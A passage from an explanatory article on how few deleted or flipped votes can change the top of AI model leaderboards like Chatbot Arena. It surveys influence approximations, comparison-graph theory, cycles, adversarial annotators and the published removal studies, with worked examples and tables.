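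Deleting one point at a time can also fail, because it never puts a point back. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, show this with five points. The most influential single point isn't one of the three whose joint deletion flattens the line, so a search that starts with it can never reach the best set of three. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* found only artificial examples of such failures, but Konrad and Kuschnig found a real one in a trial of microcredit in Mongolia. There the step-by-step search went wrong, and its result fell further short of the optimum as it deleted more households. In most of their other datasets, the search came close to the largest possible effect, even when it picked different points from the optimal set.

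### Newton corrections

One cheap improvement on AMIP takes account of the fact that a deleted comparison no longer contributes to XᵀVX. In logistic regression this means dividing its influence score by 1 − h_n, where

h_n = p_n(1 − p_n) x_nᵀ(XᵀVX)⁻¹x_n

is its leverage. The result is the one-step Newton score, named after Newton's method for solving equations. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, recommend adding up these corrected scores in place of the ordinary ones, which keeps the advantage that a sort finds the best set. They tested both on classifiers for images, sound and email with 512 to 3,294 parameters and between 1,600 and 9,600 training examples. The ordinary scores usually underestimated the effect of removing data, while the corrected ones came close to the true effect.

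On a leaderboard the correction is usually tiny. Leverages add up to the number of free scores, so with 63 scores and 57,477 comparisons the average leverage is about 0.001, and the correction divides by about 0.999. Rubinstein and Hopkins likewise found that corrected and uncorrected influence estimates agree when examples far outnumber parameters. Shiffman and colleagues suggest, as a rough threshold, trusting AMIP only with at least hundreds of observations and ideally thousands.

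Low leverage doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. In the 97–3 example, every match between B and C has a leverage of 0.01, so the correction raises the estimated effect of deleting one loss only from 0.333 to 0.337, while the true effect is 0.405. Most of the error arises because a single Newton step uses the old values of the p(1 − p) terms, which shrink as B's score rises and its chance of beating C moves closer to 1. Linear regression has no such terms, so one step gives the exact answer.

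Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, work out how these errors grow. They study a full Newton step, which recomputes the matrix without the whole deleted set, in a logistic regression with n examples, d parameters and k deletions. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the largest error of the Newton step over all sets of k is of the order of

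(k² + kd)/n²

and the largest difference between the Newton step and the sum of ordinary influence scores is of the order of

(k² + k^(1/2) d^(3/2))/n²

The Newton step is clearly more accurate when there are many more parameters than deletions. Its worst-case advantage disappears when there are many more deletions than parameters, because k² then dominates both expressions, and doubling the number of deletions roughly quadruples the error. A search for two or three decisive votes is therefore much more reliable than a search for a thousand. The rates are only a guide for leaderboards, because the proof assumes normally distributed features, and the rows of a Bradley–Terry model are far from normally distributed.

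The full Newton step also needs a new matrix inverse for every candidate set. It can check a set already found, but a plain sort can't find the best set for it.

### Exact answers and guarantees

For some linear regressions, it is possible to find the most influential set exactly. Konrad and Kuschnig do this when the conclusion depends on a single coefficient, after the analyst has subtracted the effect of any other variables. Deleting a set S then lowers the coefficient by

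Σ x_i r_i / Σ x_j²

where r_i is the residual in the full fit, the top sum covers the deleted points and the bottom sum covers the points that remain. The top behaves as AMIP expects, with each point adding its own share. But every deletion also shrinks the bottom, which magnifies the effect of all the others, and that is how masking arises.

The algorithm starts with a guess η for this ratio. It scores each point as x_i r_i + ηx_i², takes the k points with the highest scores, and computes the ratio for that set. That value becomes the new η, and the process repeats until the set stops changing. Konrad and Kuschnig prove that it always ends at the best set of size k. In their timing tests, it typically needed three rounds, and it found the best 100,000 points to delete out of a million in less than 0.2 seconds. In two of seven microcredit trials, deleting one household changed the sign of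 the estimated effect on profit.

The method relies on that ratio. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't have it because the model's fitted probabilities change with every deletion. Konrad and Kuschnig write that general estimators of this kind may still need approximation.

Another approach, though a hard one, is to prove that no small influential set exists without finding the most influential one. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, found that general optimisation software was good at identifying influential sets but ran into severe computational limits when used to rule them out, even in regressions with three variables. By comparison, a leaderboard with 64 models has 63 free scores.

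Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, got much further. They separate the first-order effect of a deletion, which a sort can maximise, from the higher-order effects, and put an upper limit on how much the latter could add for any set of a given size. The resulting guarantee holds for every dataset, although it may be too loose to be useful. They applied it to 14 published regressions, including one on whether democracies report economic growth more accurately than dictatorships do:

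| Regression | Observations | AMIP | One at a time | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies and growth figures | 3,895 | 136 | 110 | 29 |
| Cash transfers, least robust case | 4,543 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, most robust case | 10,368 | 570 | 555 | 178 |
| Oregon Medicaid, one health measure | 23,361 | 257 | 257 | 77 |

The middle columns show how many deletions each search needed to change the sign of the result, and the last column gives a proven lower bound on the number needed. For the least robust cash-transfer result, the best search matches the lower bound, so the minimum is exactly 5. For the growth regression, the minimum is between 29 and 110. AMIP's answer of 136 was therefore at least 26 too high, but less than five times the true minimum.

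These guarantees don't extend to the Bradley–Terry model. Rubinstein and Hopkins describe linear regression as a first step toward logistic regression, where a proof would also have to bound how much the fitted probabilities can change.

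## What makes a ranking easy to overturn?

The influence of a comparison depends partly on which other comparisons surround it. Statisticians represent these comparisons with a comparison graph, in which each model is a point and a line joins any two models that someone has compared. Much of the theory of paired comparisons concerns the shape of this graph.

### When scores exist at all

The comparison graph has to be connected. If no chain of comparisons leads from one group of models to another, the two groups can't be ranked on one scale.

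Even when all the models are connected, a model that wins every match has no finite score, because raising its score always raises the likelihood. According to Fang and colleagues, Ford proved in 1957 that unique, finite scores exist if and only if, however the models are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

Deletions can break this condition. If a model has 97 wins and 3 losses, deleting the three losses leaves it unbeaten, and the fit has no solution. Analysts can prevent this by adding a small penalty on large scores or a Bayesian prior (an assumption about plausible scores). The unbeaten model then gets a finite score, but that score depends on the penalty or prior as well as the votes.

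### Comparisons as an electrical circuit

Suppose two models have met n times and one of them wins with probability p. In a large sample, the variance of their fitted score gap (the square of its standard error) is about

1 / (n p(1 − p))

We can treat each comparison as a wire with conductance p(1 − p), so n comparisons in parallel have conductance np(1 − p). The resistance between the two models is the reciprocal, 1/(np(1 − p)), which equals the variance of their gap.

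This also works for models that were never compared directly. If A has been compared with B, and B with C, the gap between A and C is the sum of two gaps estimated from separate votes. Because these estimates are independent, their variances add, as resistances do in series. A second, separate route from A to C gives another estimate of the same gap. Combining the two estimates optimally adds their precisions (the reciprocals of their variances), as conductances add in parallel. The variance of the estimated gap between two models is the resistance of the whole network between them, called the effective resistance. Chen (2023), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, points out that this is also the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance that any unbiased estimate can have.

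Suppose four equally good models are compared 600 times in total, and each comparison adds 1/4 to the conductance between the two models compared. In a chain A–B–C–D with 200 comparisons per link, each link has a conductance of 50 and so a resistance of 0.02. The three resistances add up, giving the estimated gap between A and D a variance of 0.06. In a round robin with 100 comparisons for each of the six pairs, each link has a conductance of 25. The direct link between A and D contributes 25 and the routes through B and C contribute 12.5 each, for a total conductance of 50 and a variance of 0.02.

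Variance is not the same as fragility, however. The table adds two more designs and shows how many deletions would erase a lead of 0.1 between A and D.

| Design, 600 comparisons | Variance of the A–D gap | Largest effect of one deletion | Deletions to erase a lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin, 100 per pair | 0.02 | 0.01 | about 10 |
| Star, 200 between B and each other model | 0.04 | 0.01 | about 10 |
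| Chain, 200 per link | 0.06 | 0.01 | about 10 |
| Chain with links of 290, 20 and 290 | 0.23 | 0.1 | 1 |

The even chain has three times the variance of the round robin but about the same removal count, because of how influence works. In circuit terms, a comparison's influence is the surprise in its result times the voltage drop across its link when one unit of current flows from A to D. In the even chain, all the current passes through every link, so each of the 600 comparisons can move the gap by 0.01. In the round robin, only the 100 direct comparisons of A and D can move it that much, while another 400 have half that effect and the 100 between B and C have none.

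The variance is the sum of the squared effects, which is 600 × 0.01² for the chain and 100 × 0.01² + 400 × 0.005² for the round robin. A high variance can therefore come from many comparisons with modest effects or from a few with large effects, and only a few large effects make a ranking fragile. In the last row of the table, every gap between one of A and B and one of C and D depends on the same 20 comparisons. Sports rankings that span eras have this problem to some extent, because players mostly compete against their contemporaries.

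### How much the design matters with many models

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how the accuracy of the scores depends on the graph. They studied the minimax error, which is the error of the best possible method when the true scores are as unfavourable as they can be. With M models and N comparisons, the total squared error across all the scores can't shrink faster than

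M²/N

up to a constant. A round robin achieves this rate. So does a star, in which every model meets a single reference model, and so do expanders, which are graphs where each model meets only a few others but no large group is poorly connected to the rest. In a chain, a ring or a barbell (two round robins joined by one pair), the error is at least of the order of M³/N. Doubling the number of models then requires at least about eight times as many comparisons for the same total error, instead of four.

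If all M models are equally good, the circuit gives the exact variance of the estimated difference between two of them after N comparisons. The variance is 4(M − 1)/N for any two models in a round robin, 8(M − 1)/N for two outer models of a star, and 4(M − 1)²/N for the two ends of a chain. With 64 models and 57,477 comparisons, as in the Arena data, the standard errors would be about 12, 16 and 91 displayed points.

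Real leaderboards follow none of these patterns exactly, and for a long time the theory couldn't handle uneven graphs without conditions that were restrictive or hard to check. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, removed most of them. If the true scores lie within a bounded range and the graph is well enough connected, the error in every gap is, up to a constant, at most

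√(R log M) + (log M)²/λ

Here R is the effective resistance between the two models when every comparison has conductance 1. The second term depends on the whole graph through λ, the graph's algebraic connectivity, which is low when few comparisons join two large groups. In the four-model examples, λ is 400 for the round robin, 117 for the even chain and 19 for the chain with a weak middle link. When the first term is sufficiently larger than the second, the error in the gap is also approximately normal, and its variance is the effective resistance from the p(1 − p) circuit.

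Yang and Ma (2026), in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, limit the largest error in any score using λ alone. Their bound is of the order of

(log M)^(3/2) / √λ

and the fitted top-k set is correct with high probability if the true gap between places k and k + 1 is sufficiently larger than that. Extra comparisons never lower λ, so they never worsen the bound. It holds even if an adversary looks at the first results and then chooses which other pairs to compare. That is reassuring for a site like Arena, which doesn't sample all pairs equally.

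The adversary in that theorem chooses only which pairs to compare, and the outcomes are still drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. Worst-case removal selects comparisons by their outcomes, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

### Lopsided preferences

A comparison between evenly matched opponents provides 0.25 units of information about the gap between their scores, but one that the favourite wins 99% of the time provides only 0.0099. It takes about 200 of these lopsided comparisons to provide as much information as eight even ones.

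Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, examine what this does to preferences that the data don't include. In the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply:

odds(i beats k) = odds(i beats j) × odds(j beats k)

If P(i beats j) = 0.99 and P(j beats k) = 0.01, the odds are 99 and 1/99, so the model implies P(i beats k) = 0.50. If P(i beats j) is 0.98 instead, its odds fall to 49 and the implied P(i beats k) falls to 0.33. Lowering the first probability by one percentage point therefore lowers the implied probability by 17 points.

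In votes, this means that i and k have each beaten j 99 times out of 100 and have never been compared directly. They are tied, but flipping one of i's wins makes k a two-to-one favourite over i.

The rate at which the implied preference changes is

P(i beats k)(1 − P(i beats k)) / [P(i beats j)(1 − P(i beats j))]

which is about 25 in this example. It is large only when two lopsided preferences nearly cancel. If i beats j 99% of the time and j beats k 99% of the time, lowering the first to 98% changes the implied preference only from 99.99% to 99.98%. Xu and Kankanhalli's formula for the size of the sensitive region implies that, if both probabilities were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the rate would exceed 2 in about 7% of cases and 10 in about 0.3%.

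Direct comparisons between i and k largely remove the problem. A hundred such votes would have a conductance of about 25, compared with 0.5 for the route through j, so one odd result against j would barely affect the ranking.

Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for the effect in a language model. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal won 99% of its comparisons with the second. They varied how often the second beat the third, and left out comparisons between the first and third. The trained model's preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the training data. But some of the big swings occurred where the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't predict them, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in training. The experiment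 is therefore better evidence that sharp swings happen than that the formula explains them.

### When no scores fit the preferences

The Bradley–Terry model uses 63 free scores to describe the 2,016 pairwise preferences among 64 models. It can't represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If each of those preferences is 60% to 40% and each pair is compared 100 times, the three fitted scores are equal, and deleting any one comparison breaks the tie.

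If the site doubles the number of comparisons between A and B, keeping the split at 60–40, A moves into first place, C comes second and B last. If the extra comparisons are between B and C instead, B leads. People's preferences are the same in both cases, so the leader changes only because of how often the site chose each pair.

Collecting more votes in the same proportions doesn't help. With 20,000 comparisons between A and B and 10,000 for each other pair, deleting about 670 votes, or 1.7% of the data, puts C ahead of A. The ranking would pass a test that deletes 1% of the votes, even though A leads only because of how often each pair was compared.

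Pooled preferences can form a cycle even if every annotator is consistent. Imagine three equally large groups that rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A mixture model can give each group its own set of scores, but the groups are hard to identify from pooled votes. Fang and colleagues report that different mixtures can sometimes produce identical preferences. With two groups, the scores can almost always be recovered in principle if there are at least five models and every pair has been compared.

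### The margin of victory

Voting theory's counterpart to the removal count is the margin of victory, the smallest number of votes that must change to alter an election's outcome (*Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling*, 2015). *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2019) extends the idea to tournaments, where every pair of contestants has a single result. A winner's margin is then the smallest number of results that must be reversed to stop it from winning.

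The margin depends on the rule for choosing winners. Under Copeland's rule, the winner is whoever beats the most opponents, and a fast algorithm can find the margin exactly. For some other rules, Brill and colleagues prove that finding the margin is NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known. For all the rules they study, the margin is at most about half the number of contestants. *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (2020) shows that reversing one result changes a contestant's margin by at most 1, or by 2 if the contestant becomes or stops being a winner.

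This margin counts results between pairs, while a Bradley–Terry removal count is a number of individual votes. If each pair has 100 votes and the majority decides the result, reversing a 51–49 result takes two flipped votes and reversing a 99–1 result takes fifty, but each reversal adds one to the margin. So a ranking with a margin of one could be very fragile or fairly solid.

Döring and Peters (2024), in *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions*, instead count the votes that must be flipped to change the winner. In their setting, people have compared every pair the same number of times, so Borda's rule, one of those they study, ranks contestants by total wins. Flipping one of A's wins over D cuts A's lead over D by two, while flipping a vote between either of them and someone else cuts it by at most one. Overturning A's lead over D with the fewest flips therefore means reversing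 A's direct wins over D first.

Under the same conditions, this gives an exact flip count for the Bradley–Terry model too. If all the models have faced one another equally often, a higher score means more predicted wins. Each model's predicted wins match its actual wins, so the Bradley–Terry ranking is the same as the ranking by total wins. In the four-model round robin, a lead of 0.1 corresponds to about 155 wins for A and 145 for D. Putting D ahead takes six flips, or eleven deletions of A's wins over D.

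The shortcut fails on a leaderboard like Arena, where some pairs meet more often than others and the two rankings can differ.

### Annotators who vote backwards

Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016), in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, consider a population in which some annotators deliberately give the opposite of an honest answer. A share η of the comparisons comes from honest annotators and 1 − η from adversarial ones, with η above one half. If honest annotators prefer i to j with probability p, the recorded probability is

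ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

This is closer to one half than p is, with the gap multiplied by 2η − 1. If a quarter of the comparisons are adversarial, an honest preference of 60% appears as 55%.

Suh and colleagues assume that the pairs are chosen at random and that η is known. They prove that finding the correct top-k set among M models then requires a number of comparisons of the order of

M log M / ((2η − 1)²Δ²)

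where Δ is the difference in strength between the models in places k and k + 1, as a share of the top model's strength. (Strength here is exp(s), where s is the Bradley–Terry score.) No method can do better by more than a constant factor. Compared with an entirely honest population, the number of comparisons rises by a factor of about 1.6 if 10% are adversarial, 4 if 25% are, and 25 if 40% are. Annotators who answer at random do less damage, because the factor is then 1/η², or about 2.8 if 40% of the answers are random.

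Usually nobody knows η. Suh and colleagues' method for that case first estimates η from the votes, and its guarantee requires on the order of M log² M / ((2η − 1)⁴Δ⁴) comparisons. It is an open question whether a better method could avoid the extra comparisons.

Extra comparisons make it possible to identify the right models despite the adversaries, but they don't restore the removal fraction. Suppose a quarter of the comparisons in a two-option contest are adversarial, which lowers the winner's share from 60% to 55%. The removal fraction then falls from 20% to 10%, and it stays there however many more votes come from the same population.

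## How few votes changed the top of real leaderboards?

Huang and colleagues searched nine datasets, including basketball games and tennis matches, which show whether the problem is specific to AI. In 2026, Oyarhoseini and colleagues ran their own search on seven of the nine and counted flips as well as deletions. The table shows how many changes each search needed to replace the leader in eight of the datasets.

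| Dataset | Comparisons | Deletions, 2025 search | Share of the data | Deletions, 2026 search | Flips, 2026 search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 179 | 12 |
| Search Arena | 24,069 | 61 | 0.25% | – | – |
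| MT-bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball, 50 teams | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | 24 | 15 |
| Men's tennis, 10 players | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | 6 | 3 |

On Vision Arena people compare answers about images, on WebDev Arena they compare web pages and apps, and on Search Arena the models can search the web. On each of these leaderboards, deleting about a quarter of one percent of the votes or less changed the leader. (The Decoder gives the Search Arena total as 24,469, but its percentage fits the 24,069 in Huang and colleagues' description of the data.)

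Each deletion count in the table is an upper bound on the smallest number that would change the leader, since a refit can't rule out a smaller set. The two searches agree on three datasets. Huang and colleagues found smaller sets on the other four, including one of 18 votes on WebDev Arena, where the other search found 179. The leader there would have looked fairly solid based on the larger set alone.

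The number of flips was already a sign that 179 deletions was too high for WebDev Arena. Deleting a vote has more effect when the result was more surprising, so flipping a vote has about twice the effect of deleting it in an even match but only slightly more in a big upset. On the six other datasets in the 2026 search, the number of deletions is 1.5 to 2 times the number of flips. On WebDev Arena it is 15 times, and replacing 179 with 18 lowers that to 1.5.

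Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried adding votes. Nine extra votes changed the Chatbot Arena leader, even though each had the expected result, a win for the model with the higher fitted score. When the top scores are close, the choice of which pairs to show people can therefore be enough to decide which model leads. On MT-bench, Vision Arena and WebDev Arena, they found no set of such votes, up to 5% of the data, that changed the leader.

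### A public file from 2024

LMSYS (2024) released the 57,477 votes in May 2024 for a contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict which answer a person would prefer. The file is older and smaller than the live leaderboard's data. Its 64 models date from 2023 and early 2024, and by September 2026 one of the top two models on the live text leaderboard had 72,099 votes by itself.

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* (2025) announced the release of newer votes, from 140,000 conversations between 17 April and 25 July 2025, but neither removal study includes them. Arena has since published the full history of its leaderboards, but that release contains only finished rankings, and a removal test needs the individual votes.

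In early September 2026, the top two models on the live leaderboard were two displayed points apart, a score gap of 0.0115, and the leader had 27,189 votes. If most of those votes came from fairly even matches, deleting one of the leader's wins would lower its score by about 1/13,000, so a test might find that roughly 150 deletions erase the lead. The true gap could be anywhere from one to three points because the displayed scores are rounded, and the calculation ignores style control and the reweighting of votes, but the number of deletions needed is probably closer to a hundred than to two.

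### The two decisive votes

GPT-4-0125-preview, an OpenAI model from January 2024, lost both votes that changed the Chatbot Arena leader. In one, a user wanted to write Python classes that could be installed with pip, Python's package installer. GPT-4-0125-preview gave full instructions, from the folder layout to publishing the package. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, gave an outline that broke off mid-sentence, and the user preferred it.

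The other vote came from a computer science student looking for C++ projects to put on a CV. GPT-4-0125-preview suggested projects including a memory allocator, a compiler and a physics engine. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, another small model, won the vote although it ranked 45th and suggested mostly AI applications, such as chatbots and image recognition, few of which had much to do with C++. Huang and colleagues' paper lists Vicuna-13B as 22nd, while The Decoder's report lists it as 43rd.

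Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to rate how clearly the answers in each pair differed, from 1 (very similar) to 5 (one clearly better). It rated the two pairs 4.5 and 5, and favoured GPT-4-0125-preview's answer in both. In MIT News' *Study* (2026), Tamara Broderick suggests that many influential votes may be user errors, but says that nobody can know what a voter was thinking.

The disagreement with GPT-5.1 is expected, because the search selects votes with surprising results. It isn't evidence that Arena's voters are careless in general. Deleting any other losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to the same two opponents, instead of these two votes, would have had the same effect.

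Other influential votes look closer to random. In an earlier analysis from September 2025, Huang and colleagues pushed Qwen1.5-72B-Chat out of the top five by deleting five of its wins over GPT-4-1106-preview, which OpenAI released two months before GPT-4-0125-preview. They found the two models' answers similar in content and style. For example, when a user asked whether a transformer can take custom embeddings, both models began with almost the same sentence.

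### Which GPT-4 was in front?

Huang and colleagues are inconsistent about which GPT-4 version ranked first before the two votes were deleted. In one passage, the deletion moves first place from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview, and The Decoder repeats this. In another, GPT-4-1106-preview is first before the deletion. Only the second order is possible, because the deleted votes were losses for GPT-4-0125-preview, and deleting a model's losses can't lower it relative to any other model. GPT-4-0125-preview must have started second and moved up.

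The mix-up probably comes from the September 2025 analysis, which left out ties. In that analysis, deleting nine of the 39,716 votes changed the leader. All nine were wins by GPT-4-0125-preview over GPT-4-1106-preview. Deleting a model's wins lowers its score, so GPT-4-0125-preview was in front before the deletions. About 31% of the votes in the file are ties, and switching between counting them as half-wins and discarding them changes the leader even if every decisive vote is kept.

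### Were the top two simply tied?

A sceptic can answer that the two GPT-4 versions were equally good, so it's no surprise that a couple of votes separate them. About this pair the sceptic is right, and the removal count itself shows it. The variance of a score gap is roughly the sum of the squared effects of all the votes. If two votes with effects e₁ and e₂ account for the whole gap, then

standard error ≥ √(e₁² + e₂²) ≥ gap/√2

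The lead was therefore at most √2 (about 1.4) standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance. In general, a lead that m deletions can erase is at most about √m standard errors, so a lead that three or fewer deletions can erase is never statistically significant.

The leader's 77% survival rate under random deletion supports the same conclusion. The leaders of the other eight datasets survived every trial, but that is weak evidence that they were clearly ahead. A lead of just 0.3 standard errors would survive all 100 trials about 87% of the time, according to the formula for random deletion.

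Huang and colleagues tested how much the near tie mattered by removing the leader's closest rivals. After they removed all the second-placed model's matches, changing the leader required deleting 38 votes. After they removed the matches of the second- to fifth-placed models, it required deleting 63. They report these as 0.07% and 0.1% of the original 57,477 votes, but the true shares are somewhat higher because fewer votes remained after the rivals were removed.

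This only partly answers the sceptic, because even the wider leads may have been within the margin of error. In a contest between two options, a lead that can be erased by deleting 63 votes is statistically significant only if there are fewer than about 1,030 votes in total. The average model in this file has about 1,800. The comparison is rough, since upsets count for more than ordinary votes.

Another response is to test a ranking that already allows for uncertainty. Huang and colleagues used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws votes at random, with repeats allowed, and refits the ranking model to each draw. The spread of the resulting scores gives a confidence interval, and models whose intervals overlap can share a rank. Deleting 29 votes let another model join the group tied for first. This is a milder change than a reversal because no model overtook another. Any sharp cut-off is also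 likely to have some model just outside it.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to overtake its neighbour and end up with its whole 95% confidence interval above the neighbour's. Where they found such a reversal, it took on average about 13 times as many changes as swapping the two models' ranks. On the Chatbot Arena file, deleting 2 votes swapped the models in 22nd and 23rd place, and deleting 19 separated their intervals in the new order. On Vision Arena, the numbers were 4 and 43.

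For each dataset, Oyarhoseini and colleagues chose the boundary closest to meeting the stricter test, rather than the boundary for first place. The separated intervals also look more convincing than they should, because an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if nobody selected the votes by their outcome.

The two-vote result adds little for readers who already treat models with overlapping rank spreads as tied. It matters more when only first place counts. Companies use these rankings in marketing, as The Decoder notes, and a company can advertise that its model ranks first even when it is tied with another.

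### Lower places and whole models

First place on the Chatbot Arena file wasn't even the easiest to change. Huang and colleagues also looked for the fewest deletions that would bring a new model into the top 3, 5, 10 or 20:

| Set of models | Human votes | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Top 3 | 29 | 24 |
| Top 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Top 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Top 20 | 1 | 2 |

Among the human votes, deleting a single match that Gemini Pro had won against Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct was enough to drop Gemini Pro out of the top ten. Changing the top three required the most deletions. In every case, the deleted votes involved at least one of the two models that changed places.

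The overall ranking is much more stable than any one boundary. Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured this stability with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In the Chatbot Arena data, τ was still about 0.994 after the 30 most damaging deletions they could find, and about 0.985 after 30 flips. With 64 models, this means about 6 and 15 of the 2,016 pairs changed order. Rankings from smaller datasets changed much more, with 30 flips lowering τ to about 0.65 on WebDev Arena and almost to zero for the 278 tennis matches.

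Removing a whole model changes the data more than deleting a few votes, but it is also more realistic, because sites retire old models. For each ranking, Oyarhoseini and colleagues predicted which model's removal would change the ranking most. They then removed that model and all its matches, and compared the order of the remaining models before and after.

| Dataset | Share of matches removed | Others that changed place | Largest move |
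|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 6.2% | 28 | 10 places |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 6.2% | 25 | 5 places |
| Vision Arena | 14.1% | 2 | 2 places |
| WebDev Arena | 23.2% | 5 | 2 places |
| MT-bench, expert votes | 30.3% | 0 | none |
| NBA basketball | 0.5% | 27 | 13 places |
| Men's tennis | 24.1% | 2 | 2 places |

If the Bradley–Terry model described people's preferences exactly, removing one opponent would only make the other scores noisier. In practice, some language models do unusually well or badly against a particular opponent, and removing that opponent also removes the advantage or handicap. Both effects probably occur on Chatbot Arena, where many models have such similar scores that losing a random 6% of the votes would also make them trade places. Still, only about 29 of the remaining 1,953 pairs changed order.

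Across the datasets, the best predictor of how much removing a model changed the ranking was the number of matches it had played, though the correlation was a modest 0.41. The basketball data were an exception, because removing a team that had played in only 0.5% of the games (the average was 4%) moved another team 13 places. The data span the league's whole history, so the removed team may have been an important link between teams that rarely or never met.

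### Human judges, AI judges and MT-bench

MT-bench stands out among the language-model datasets because changing its leader took 2.7% of the comparisons. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its carefully constructed prompts and its 58 expert annotators, mostly graduate students. The experts can't be the main reason, because MT-bench was also fairly sturdy when an AI model did the judging. The September 2025 analysis, which left out ties, allows the most direct comparison:

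| Dataset | Judge | Deletions | Share | Leader's win rate against second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Human | 9 of 39,716 | 0.02% | 55.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 4 of 34,297 | 0.01% | 53.7% |
| MT-bench | Human | 83 of 2,575 | 3.2% | 62.8% |
| MT-bench | AI | 27 of 2,180 | 1.2% | 51.7% |

Replacing people with an AI judge changes the share of votes that must be deleted to change the top of the leaderboard by a factor of two or three. Going from Chatbot Arena to MT-bench changes that share more than a hundredfold with either kind of judge. Rankings from AI judges aren't consistently more or less fragile than rankings from people. On Chatbot Arena, the human ranking took nine deletions and the AI ranking four when ties were left out, but the human ranking took two and the AI ranking nine when ties were included.

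The remaining possible explanation is MT-bench's good prompts, which are the same for both kinds of judge, but they didn't make the rest of its ranking robust. Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed MT-bench's top two by deleting 13 comparisons, or 0.39%, and could also do it by flipping only seven. The experts and questions were the same for second place as for first, so GPT-4's large lead over the runner-up, Claude-v1, must explain much of why first place was harder to change.

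MT-bench also has only six models, and that matters more than it might seem. Suppose that M equally good models have all met equally often. Deleting a direct match between two of them moves their score gap by 2(M − 1)/N, so to erase a small gap g one has to delete a share

g / (2(M − 1))

of the data, as long as there are enough direct matches to delete. With six models that is g/10, and with 64 it is g/126. The same lead therefore looks about 13 times more fragile on the larger leaderboard, simply because most of the votes there concern other models.

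This makes it hard to apply a single threshold to every leaderboard. In the slides for their 2026 conference talk, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues call a finding questionable if removing less than 1% of the data can change it. In a balanced contest with 64 models and 57,477 votes, deleting the most influential 1% could overturn a lead of more than 100 displayed points. The top two models on the live leaderboard in September 2026 were two points apart, so a leaderboard of that size has little chance of passing the 1% test. A fairer measure would count the deletions as a share of the votes that involve either of the two models.

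Experts and good prompts may still be part of the reason for GPT-4's large lead, and Huang and colleagues observed many fewer ties on MT-bench than on Chatbot Arena. Separating the explanations would require experts and ordinary visitors to judge the same models on the same prompts.

### Proposed changes to leaderboards

Most of Huang and colleagues' proposals are meant to improve the votes. Voters could state how confident they are, mediators could review their choices, and sites could send specialised prompts to people with the right knowledge. Sites could also sort prompts by type, so that models compete on factual questions separately from creative writing. MIT News describes ideas like these as suggestions and notes that the study didn't focus on fixes.

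Confidence ratings would be easy to add, because Arena's fitting procedure already weights votes. They would help if confident voters favoured the better model by a wider margin than hesitant ones. But if a confident vote counted three times as much as a hesitant one, deleting a few confident votes would do more damage to the ranking. The ratings also might not catch misclicks, because a visitor who clicks the wrong button may be confident about the answer they meant to choose.

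Expert judges may tell models apart more reliably, but a public leaderboard is meant to show what ordinary users like, and experts may like something else. Separate rankings for each type of prompt could reveal larger differences between models, but each ranking would have fewer votes, and there would be more chances for a model to rank first by luck.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest studying versions of the Bradley–Terry model that are less sensitive to outliers. Such a model would probably have given less weight to the two decisive votes, because both were big upsets. But some upsets reflect real preferences. If one user in ten prefers the weaker model's answers, a method that discounts those votes will exaggerate the stronger model's lead.

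Huang and colleagues also want users of leaderboards to run the removal test before publishing results. If a result is fragile, they propose that a site report it cautiously, delay the update or collect more data for the models concerned. Collecting more data would require many new comparisons. When they added 12 chosen to reduce the uncertainty about one model, its confidence interval narrowed by less than 1% on average in every dataset. Cautious reporting takes less work, since a site can declare a shared first place without collecting more data.

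Neither MIT News nor The Decoder reports a reply from Arena to the removal results. The Decoder mentions only that Arena's operators rejected an earlier accusation, from May 2025, that the site favoured big providers, partly by letting them test many model variants in private and list only the best. When Arena released its leaderboard history, it wrote in general terms that it had acted internally on insights from outside discussions and studies.

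## How many forged or careless votes can a ranking withstand?

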